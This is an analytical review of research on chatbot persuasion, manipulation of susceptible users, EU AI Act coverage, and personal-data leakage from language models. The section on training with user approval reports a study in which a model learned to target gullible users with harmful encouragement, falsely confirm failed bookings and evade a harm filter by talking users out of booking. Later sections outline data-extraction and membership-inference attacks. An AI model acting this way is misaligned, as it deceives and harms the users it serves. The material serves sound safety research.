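People develop some trust in a chatbot that has been right for weeks, and they keep that trust when it makes a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered questions over five conversations with an adviser. In some versions, they learned after each conversation whether their updated answer was correct. In one example, the model gave good advice four times and then talked the participant out of a correct answer. Conversations with the model also persuaded people more than fixed hints or conversations with human persuaders did.

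People can reasonably believe an adviser who has just been right four times in a row, so the problem is hard to fix. Telling them to be suspicious of every answer would protect them from bad advice, but they would also lose the benefit of good advice.

People may also resist a machine's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw an AI's position as fixed, so arguing with it seemed pointless.

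People may not notice that generated text has influenced them. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which 86% of participants followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Following good advice is not a problem, but people who don't know where an opinion came from can't easily revise it when they learn that the source was unreliable.

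### Training on users' approval

Paid raters have some protection against manipulation because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. A thumbs-up button in a chat window removes this protection because the person giving the rating has just been telling the model about their life.

Williams and colleagues tested what such training could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used about 128,000 opening situations of four types. Users talked to a chatbot therapist, tried to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones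 less likely, and repeated this over several rounds of new conversations.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned to behave that way within a few rounds. As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When the booking system failed, the model told users that their bookings had gone through. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.

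Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would approve of harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues then made most of their simulated users sensible. In the most demanding version, only 2% of users would approve of it. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other 98% as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The results held even when the notes didn't say that the 2% were gullible.

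A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose 98% of users are independent and like only good advice, while the other 2% are gullible and like only harmful encouragement. A model that always gives good advice gets a thumbs up 98% of the time, but one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes gets a thumbs up every time. Training therefore rewards the model for finding the gullible users, even though this raises its approval by only two percentage points.

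A developer could easily miss the problem. The model trained with 2% gullible users did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Reading transcripts might not help much either, because a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including no gullible users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on the tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training on user approval also made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion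 parameters.

All the users in this experiment were simulated. Some rewarded manipulation because the researchers had prompted them to, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many people are gullible. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target users who reward manipulation, if the model can recognise them. It doesn't show that the model made anyone gullible. In the terms of the previous section, susceptibility was a moderator here, although a person may well become more susceptible to other harms if a chatbot encourages them to go back to drugs.

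### How far conversations move real people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was a human or a machine.

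| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The figure for AI comes from the first two studies, while the canvassers took part in the third, where AI beat them by 5.9 points. The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have said in their place.

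The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied.

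The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, which sounds legitimate, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. If people judge a case by how many arguments it contains, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, whether or not anyone intended this. The data can't show whether this happened, because a longer list of arguments is also more likely to include one that the reader finds convincing for good reasons.

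The AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

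These participants had also agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

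Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects come to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

This doesn't mean that people are good at resisting covert arguments. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people don't spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Covert arguments might be much more effective on subjects that users raise every day, such as their health or a difficult relationship.

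Experiments on personal decisions give some support to this worry. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised experiment with 233 people on financial and emotional decisions. As Smith and colleagues summarise it, chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful choices without being told which tactics to use. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's beliefs also shifted after talking to manipulative models, but the standardised effects were small (around 0.15 to 0.17). The researchers measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the shifts lasted.

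It also isn't clear whether models influence people when nobody tells them to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear effect when the model was told to argue for one side, but no concerning effect when it only informed people. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, opinions shifted even when the model wasn't told to persuade.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were very persuasive in practice, we should see the effects by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but a weaker one to claims of a vulnerability impact, because harm to a small group of users could easily go unnoticed in election results.

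### Who is easiest to influence

The average change of 0.034 standard deviations in the study by Velez and colleagues could mean that everyone moved very slightly. It could also mean that 2% of users moved by 1.7 standard deviations, which is a very large change, and nobody else moved at all. There is no particular reason to think the second happened, but the average alone can't rule it out.

Few results cover particular groups, and those that do often show no effect. *The AI's Poker Face* found no significant difference by age or gender. Existing opinions mattered more. In two of the three versions of the model, people who disagreed with it at the start shifted their opinions more, perhaps only because they had further to move.

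Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans in 49 subgroups defined by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI significantly outperformed humans in 45 of them. Only two characteristics clearly changed the size of its lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, and it was also larger among people who had agreed less with the proposal beforehand.

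These figures compare AI with human persuaders within each subgroup, so they don't show which subgroups are most susceptible. AI's lead can be steady across age groups even if some ages are easier to persuade. For example, if AI moved older people by 10 points and humans moved them by 5, while AI moved younger people by 20 and humans moved them by 15, the lead would be 5 points in both groups, even though AI moved younger people twice as far.

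Null results also need careful interpretation, because a study may be too small to detect a difference between groups. An experiment just large enough to detect a chatbot's average effect would need about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same size between two equal halves of the sample, such as older and younger people. Detecting a smaller difference would take even more participants, which is a problem for anyone studying a minority that makes up 5% of the population.

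*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides better data. In the study, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The dataset records their age, education and employment, whether they had struggled to pay their bills in the past year, and how much they thought each conversation had changed their opinion. Researchers could use it to see whether people in financial trouble become more receptive from week to week. But the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. Those who dropped out may have been the busiest or the most distressed.

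Differences linked to isolation and mental illness would probably matter most, but experiments like these are poorly suited to finding them. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants from an online panel, and acknowledge that people who wouldn't volunteer may respond differently. Someone having a breakdown is unlikely to sign up, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to manipulate them if they did. Smith and colleagues cite reports that link chatbots to psychosis and self-harm. These cases deserve attention, but they can't show how often this happens, or whether the chatbot caused the crisis or the person turned to it because they were already in crisis.

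### Whether the effect carries over to the next attempt

A lasting change of opinion is different from a lasting change in how easily someone can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained after months, but this measured what people still thought about the policy they had discussed. Those people might have been no easier to persuade about anything else, or might even have become more wary.

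*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes somewhat closer. It tested an AI instructed to either strengthen or weaken people's political views on issues including housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. Someone who has become unsure about immigration may be more easily persuaded by false stories about immigrants. They may also be more open to accurate corrections, so lower confidence isn't necessarily harmful.

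Trust in the source may matter more than confidence in any one belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report that people trusted AI more after a model argued for a conspiracy theory than after one argued against it. If that trust lasts, people who were deceived would be more open to further deception than people who heard the truth. However, later corrections reversed the effect on belief.

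The experiments with five conversations in a row suggest how exposure to generated text could make people easier to manipulate, since good advice early on can make them more willing to accept bad advice later. However, the trust in those experiments was in a single adviser. A vulnerability impact would be more worrying if it carried over to a different hazard, such as a telephone scam, but none of the experiments described here tested for that.

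Exposure might protect people if they understand what is happening. Smith and colleagues asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those whose interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. In an earlier pilot, one participant felt that the chatbot was pushing them but couldn't tell how until the labels named the tactics. It is unclear whether people still recognise these tactics once the labels are gone.

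### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit certain people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission explains how it interprets the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

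Article 5(1)(b) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the company that develops a chatbot and a business that offers it to customers.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of the last of these.
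3. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. Nobody has to intend this, but a change of opinion that never affects what the person does wouldn't count.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Losing one's savings would surely qualify, and giving an extra 14 pence to charity would not.

The second condition is the main obstacle to protecting the gullible users that Williams and colleagues simulated, because gullibility is not on the list. The ban can apply when a user is easy to influence because of a cognitive disability, but not when the user is just trusting by nature.

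A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(a), protects everyone. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to the Commission, it can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example if the system learned to game human feedback in training. Williams and colleagues produced something very close to this. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate measures to prevent harm. It may be hard to say which measures are appropriate, given that safety training improved a model's test scores without fixing its behaviour.

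Neither ban deals well with vulnerability that the text itself creates. A 45-year-old man with a decent income, no disability and plenty of friends might talk to a companion chatbot every evening for a year and gradually stop seeing anyone else. He would become easier to manipulate, but Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't apply during that year because he would have none of the vulnerabilities it lists.

The chatbot might then persuade him to put his savings into a worthless investment. A lawyer could argue that his isolation is a specific social situation, and that the Act has no rule about who must have caused it. But isolation is quite different from poverty or membership of a minority, so a court that reads the ban narrowly may reject that argument. Article 5(1)(a) looks more promising because it doesn't require him to belong to a particular group.

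Suppose that a human fraudster reaches him first. The chatbot never mentions money, but a year of its flattery has left him with nobody to ask whether the offer is genuine. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if there is a plausible causal link from the chatbot's techniques, through his distorted behaviour, to the harm, and the company would argue that the fraudster caused the loss. The term "vulnerability impact" describes this kind of indirect harm, which neither ban clearly covers.

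## How models leak personal data, and whose data leaks

A language model can give a fraudster someone's phone number and home address, because models sometimes reproduce details from the text they learned from. Sheng and colleagues named privacy as an example of a vulnerability impact, citing a study that had recovered names and phone numbers from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Later work has confirmed that models leak personal data, but it is much less clear that they leak more about some social groups than about others.

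### Memorised text, membership and stored chats

A model memorises training text when it retains particular text closely enough to reproduce or reveal it. Training requires this in a loose sense, since a model has to learn how people spell words. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2 completing an address on Main Street, San Francisco, with a correct zip code for the city. Few people would object to that, because thousands of people share the zip code.

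Verbatim memorisation is the retention of text word for word. To make it testable, Carlini and colleagues call a string $s$ of $N$ tokens extractable if some prompt $c$ makes it the model's likeliest continuation:

$$s = \arg\max_{s' : |s'| = N} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Here $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ is the probability the model assigns to the string $s'$ after the prompt $c$. The prompt has to be short, because otherwise anyone could "extract" a phone number by typing it in and asking the model to repeat it. The definition also uses the number of training documents that contain the string. The fewer documents contain it, the less likely anyone wanted the model to learn it. A phone number on a single web page counts as appearing in one document, even if the page repeats it ten times.

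It also matters whether an outsider could come up with the prompt. Developers usually test a model by giving it the beginning of a training document and checking whether it produces the rest. This test can find passages that an outsider would have little chance of reaching. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of memorisation in 95 languages, distinguishes text that is discoverable in this way from text that an attacker can extract without access to the training data.

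Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already has, such as a medical file, was in the training data. The usual clue is that models are slightly more confident about text they were trained on. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker has to know something about the person beforehand. The answer is often harmless, as when the record is a public web page. But *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that uses blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Learning that a patient's record was used to train that model reveals that the patient has cancer.

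A hacker or a software fault can also expose the conversations that a company stores on its servers. This kind of leak doesn't require the model to have memorised anything, and the remedies are the same as for any other database, such as encrypting the chats or deleting them sooner. If the developer has also trained a model on the chats, deleting one from the server doesn't remove anything the model has memorised from it. A model can also guess facts about people from the way they write, without a leaked log or a memorised record.

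### What researchers recovered from GPT-2

A large language model can memorise a few passages while doing about as well on most of its training text as on new text. Before 2020, many researchers assumed that these models memorised very little, and they associated memorisation with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data. GPT-2's error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, but this is an average over 40 gigabytes, which a few memorised passages would barely change.

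Carlini and colleagues looked for passages that GPT-2 had memorised from its training data. They generated 600,000 short texts with the model, used statistical tests to find those to which it assigned unexpectedly high probability, and selected 1,800 to check by hand. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. The model had memorised 604 of the 1,800.

Most of these were dull, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences, but 46 named individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls him Peter W. and reports that his information was on only six web pages, all professional.

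None of this was secret, because GPT-2 was trained only on public web pages. Carlini and colleagues argue that revealing it can still violate privacy, because privacy depends on context as well as secrecy. The person in the example had posted his details so that people could contact him about a software project. If a chatbot gave those details to a stranger who asked about something else, it would be using them for a purpose he never agreed to.

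The researchers picked 1,800 of the most suspicious texts to read from the 600,000 generated, so 604 out of 1,800 is not a leak rate. They found contact details for only 16 private individuals, but would have found more if they had read the rest. A stranger who wanted Peter W.'s phone number could have found it much faster with a search engine, so GPT-2 can have raised his exposure only slightly. A model trained on private text, such as emails, poses a greater risk.

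Models can leak memorised text without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 sample texts that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do. Chatbots further trained on human ratings also leak. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered personal information about dozens of people. Neither study shows that any social group was more exposed than another, which limits their use as examples of a vulnerability impact. Carlini and colleagues sorted what they found by type of content, not by who the people were.

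### Repetition, size and the long tail

Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it sees, and each extra copy of a sentence raises that sentence's probability further. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chance of memorisation rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 would then raise that chance about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

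A bigger model has more room to store details that help it predict only one document. In one family of models that Luo and colleagues tested, a model with 1.3 billion parameters exactly reproduced 0.32% of the sampled passages, and one with 13 billion reproduced 1.56%. But in another family, the largest model memorised less than the middle one.

If copies were all that mattered, people who appear in only a few documents would be fairly safe. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has given a theoretical argument for why they may not be:

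1. Real data has a long tail. A few kinds of example are very common and a great many are rare, so even a large training set contains many kinds exactly once.
2. From a single example, a model can't tell whether it has met a rare kind, which will turn up again, or a fluke that never will.
3. If it is a rare kind, the model needs to fit that example closely to do well on the next one, because it has no others to learn from.
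4. If it is a fluke, fitting it costs very little, since nothing similar will come up.
5. The most accurate model therefore fits both, and memorises the flukes along with the rare kinds.

Suppose a tenth of the cases a model will handle belong to kinds that appeared once in its training data. If fitting those single examples gets 80% of these cases right, and ignoring them would get 50% right, then ignoring them would lower the model's overall accuracy by three percentage points. A developer competing on accuracy won't want to accept that loss.

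Someone's phone number is a fluke in this sense, because it doesn't help to predict anyone else's. But the argument was originally about programs that assign labels, and fitting a label to an example is different from reproducing a paragraph. The argument therefore gives good reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that rare records are at risk in language models.

The argument is also consistent with the findings on repetition, because a record can be rare, in that few others resemble it, and still appear in many copies. Peter W.'s phone number was on several pages, but no pattern in other people's numbers would have helped GPT-2 predict it.

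In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised collection of text. They invented files on job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's "portal number". When the number followed from the rest of the file by a simple rule, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models memorised which number belonged to which applicant, because that was the only way they could improve.

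The researchers then mixed a few applicants with unpredictable numbers into a large set of easy examples. Rare, hard examples among easy ones are especially prone to memorisation, partly because developers usually stop training when the model's average performance on new text stops improving. Easy examples dominate that average, so training can continue long after the model has started to memorise the hard ones.

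### What newer models give away

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has the most reassuring result. Google DeepMind sampled passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. The Gemma 3 models memorised much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. An automatic detector found no personal information in the memorised output, even though the detector tends to raise false alarms. Google DeepMind concludes that the rate of personal information in memorised output is low and "below our detection thresholds".

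That does not show that the rate is zero. Finding no personal information in 1,000 memorised passages, for instance, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. The test also covered only output that matched 50 tokens of training data exactly or nearly exactly. If a model got a phone number right but most of the surrounding words wrong, the passage would not count as memorised, so the detector would not check it. Still, the developers had filtered some personal information out of the training data, and the result suggests that such filtering helps.

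A test that takes only the model's likeliest continuation can also miss leaks that occur in ordinary use, because chatbots draw their words at random. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, use a measure that allows for this. If a single attempt has a probability $q$ of producing the memorised text, then the number of attempts $n$ needed to produce it at least once with probability $p$ is

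$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the text, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it. A single test of the prompt will therefore almost certainly miss the leak, even though a chatbot that receives the same prompt thousands of times will almost certainly produce it. The paper also compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which start from blanked-out text and fill in the gaps over several steps. The diffusion models leaked less personal data in a matched test, so memorisation depends partly on how a model generates text.

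Fine-tuning is a bigger worry than pretraining in that organisations often do it with private records. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital to write follow-up plans, a task to which the patients' names were irrelevant. They then gave each model the exact words that came before a name, plus its first letter, and let the model continue the text.

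The smallest Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but the correct answers included only 15 different names in both cases. The 25 before fine-tuning were presumably lucky guesses at common names, since the hospital's records were private. In a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, the number of correct names fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. Counting correct names without checking how many the model could guess before fine-tuning would greatly exaggerate the leak. The attacker in this test also had most of the patient's file already, which few outsiders would.

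Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect either, once they stopped training at the right moment. Repetition and size still seem to be good general predictors in pretraining, but they are poor predictors of which patient a fine-tuned model will expose.

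### Rare area codes in the Enron emails

The most direct test of unequal leakage in language models comes from research on unlearning. European data protection law gives people a right to have a company delete their data. If a model has been trained on that data, the sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

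Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, measured how well this works with a score called PrivLeak:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

AUC measures how well a membership inference test works. It is the probability that the test scores a random record the model was supposed to forget higher than a random record that wasn't in its training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the AUC is 0.5 for a retrained model and 0.6 for an unlearned one, PrivLeak is 0.2. A PrivLeak of zero means that the test can't tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. A negative PrivLeak is also bad, because it means that the test scores the forgotten records suspiciously low compared with a retrained model.

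Researchers usually test unlearning on randomly chosen records, so they mostly test ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. Phone numbers with the Houston area code, 713, appear 135,307 times in them, but a number with the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, 484, appears only once. A random sample of the emails will almost never include that number.

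They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails, of which it later had to forget 100. They then made a second version of the training data, in which those 100 emails were the same except that every phone number had the area code 484. Since nothing else had changed, any difference in leakage had to come from the area code. In a third version, the emails to forget were real ones with the rarest codes. With one of the three membership tests, PrivLeak came out as follows:

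| | Random emails | The same emails with the rarest code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent (training in reverse on the emails) | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB (moving away from the old model on these emails only) | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning (training with added noise) | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Across most combinations of model, dataset, unlearning method and test, the rare records leaked at least 20% more than the random ones. The table also shows that the emails with the rarest code leaked 49% more before any unlearning, so unlearning didn't create the difference. The methods reduced leakage for everyone but didn't remove the difference.

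Some of the results go the other way. With Llama-2, a larger model, gradient ascent gave −0.562 for random emails and −0.430 for the altered ones, so the random emails leaked more. Some of the biggest percentage increases also come from tiny baselines. One method's score rose 362% with GPT-2, but only from 0.027 to 0.124. All 100 altered emails also had the same area code, so the model may partly have learned that this code was common in its training data rather than learning 100 separate records.

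Wei and colleagues explain in a footnote that "minority" in their title means any under-represented part of the data that shares a value, whether or not that value is demographic. Their other experiments used email domains and the year of a court judgment. A wealthy executive in Allentown belongs to the minority in this sense, while a cleaner in Houston from a persecuted ethnic group does not. The results support the idea that rare details are easier to detect in a language model. Showing that a social group is at greater risk would also require evidence that its members' details are rare in the training data, which could vary a lot between datasets.

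### Patients whose records stand out

Knolle and colleagues compared social groups, but in models that diagnose patients rather than write text. They used seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so every record was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the rest. They compared how confident the two sets of models were about each record and used this to calculate a separate AUC for it. Earlier audits had mostly calculated one AUC for the whole dataset.

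The overall AUCs were close to 0.5, which looks like guessing, but for a few patients the attack worked almost every time. If an attack has an AUC of 1 for 1% of patients and 0.5 for everyone else, the average is only 0.505. Bigger models put more patients at risk. In a set of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest.

The researchers then looked at the most exposed 1% of records, meaning those that were easiest to detect. In the emergency department data, the share belonging to Black patients was 31% higher in this group than in the data as a whole. The share belonging to patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, was 126% higher. If 10% of all records came from Medicaid patients, for example, about 23% of the most exposed records would. Among mammograms, images with findings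 suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset.

The long-tail argument seems to apply here, because the groups over-represented among the exposed records were mostly small. But the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so something else must matter too. For example, Medicaid patients may have more complicated medical histories, which would make their records more unusual.

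These are real social groups, which makes the study better evidence of unequal risk than the one on area codes. But the attack only confirms that a record was in the training data, and doesn't reveal its contents. The attacker must also have some of the record already, although for some patients basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs were enough. And the models produced diagnoses and predictions, not sentences. Knolle and colleagues say their method could work on models that generate text, but training hundreds of large ones would be very expensive. They leave open whether the differences between groups extend to other kinds of attack, such as extraction.

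A developer who tests a language model on a random sample of its training data, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma 3, learns how exposed the average record is. The result could be excellent even if a few people were badly exposed.

### Smaller languages

Speakers of smaller languages might also face more leaks, since their languages make up the long tail of the training data. Luo and colleagues studied 95 languages and found that, among languages the model treats as similar, those with less training data tended to have higher memorisation. This did not hold across all the languages, and in many cases models memorised less text in languages with little training data than in those with a lot.

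The relationship is fairly weak. For one model, the correlation between the amount of training data and exact memorisation was −0.13 across all languages, and −0.24 after accounting for similarity. For the largest model in another family, it was slightly positive even after this adjustment. Luo and colleagues measured how much text of any kind the models reproduced, which can include text that exposes no private information, such as a government notice in a small language.

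The evidence on personal data covers only large languages. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a model on made-up financial documents in seven European languages, and recovered more names from the English and Spanish documents than from the German, Italian or Swedish ones. The differences were typically two to four percentage points, and names in the bigger languages were no safer. English, which has by far the most training data, was among the most exposed.

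*The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2025) compared medical text in English, Spanish, French and Italian, and found that the most exposed language depended on the test. When the researchers gave each model the first five words of a sentence, they recovered more than 8,000 passages in Italian and fewer than 1,000 in English. With membership inference, English was the most exposed. They started from a different model for each language, so the differences may have as much to do with the models as with the languages.

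*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes memorisation in languages with little training data as extremely under-explored. It cites a machine translation study in which models for very small languages mostly retrieved sentences from their training data instead of translating. A chatbot could plausibly reproduce personal details in such a language in a similar way, but so far there is no good evidence that speakers of small languages are more likely to have their personal data leaked.

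### Removing copies, adding noise and unlearning

The simplest defence is deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues recommend it, but warn that it can't prevent every leak. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but that doesn't help if the same phone number is on several different pages. A more thorough search for repeated passages would catch some of these. But an unusual record that appears only once will remain after deduplication. Deduplication could easily reduce the total number of leaks while leaving people with unusual records as exposed as before.

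Differential privacy is more ambitious. At each step of training, the software limits how much any one record can change the model, then adds random noise to hide what remains. This gives a mathematical guarantee. If $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ by one record, $A$ is the training procedure and $S$ is any set of possible results, then

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

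where $\delta$ is a very small number. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, sets how strong the protection is. With a budget of 1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. With a budget of 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which guarantees very little on paper, although real attacks may do much worse than the limit allows. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a study of medical imaging, treats the choice of budget as a matter of policy, because researchers can measure the trade-off between privacy and usefulness but can't say which point on it is right.

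The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has ten X-rays in the data, protecting each as a separate record protects the patient less than protecting all ten together. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients were more exposed than the guarantee for a single record would allow, and recommended applying the guarantee to each patient instead.

Differential privacy protects everyone, including people with very unusual records, but it may also reduce accuracy the most for those people. Carlini and colleagues note that it often makes models less accurate because they fail to learn the long tail of rare cases. Suppose that only three patients in a hospital's data have a certain disease. If no single record can have much influence on the model, the model can't learn much about the disease from three. A group with few records could therefore get better privacy but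 worse diagnoses, from models that are often already less accurate for such groups.

Studies disagree about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which models with strong privacy guarantees performed almost as well as unprotected ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy removed most of what their language models had gained from fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues found that it reduced one measure of leakage by more than 60% on the hospital data, but training was unstable. A small average loss of accuracy could also hide a large loss for a small group, just as an average leak rate can hide a few exposed patients.

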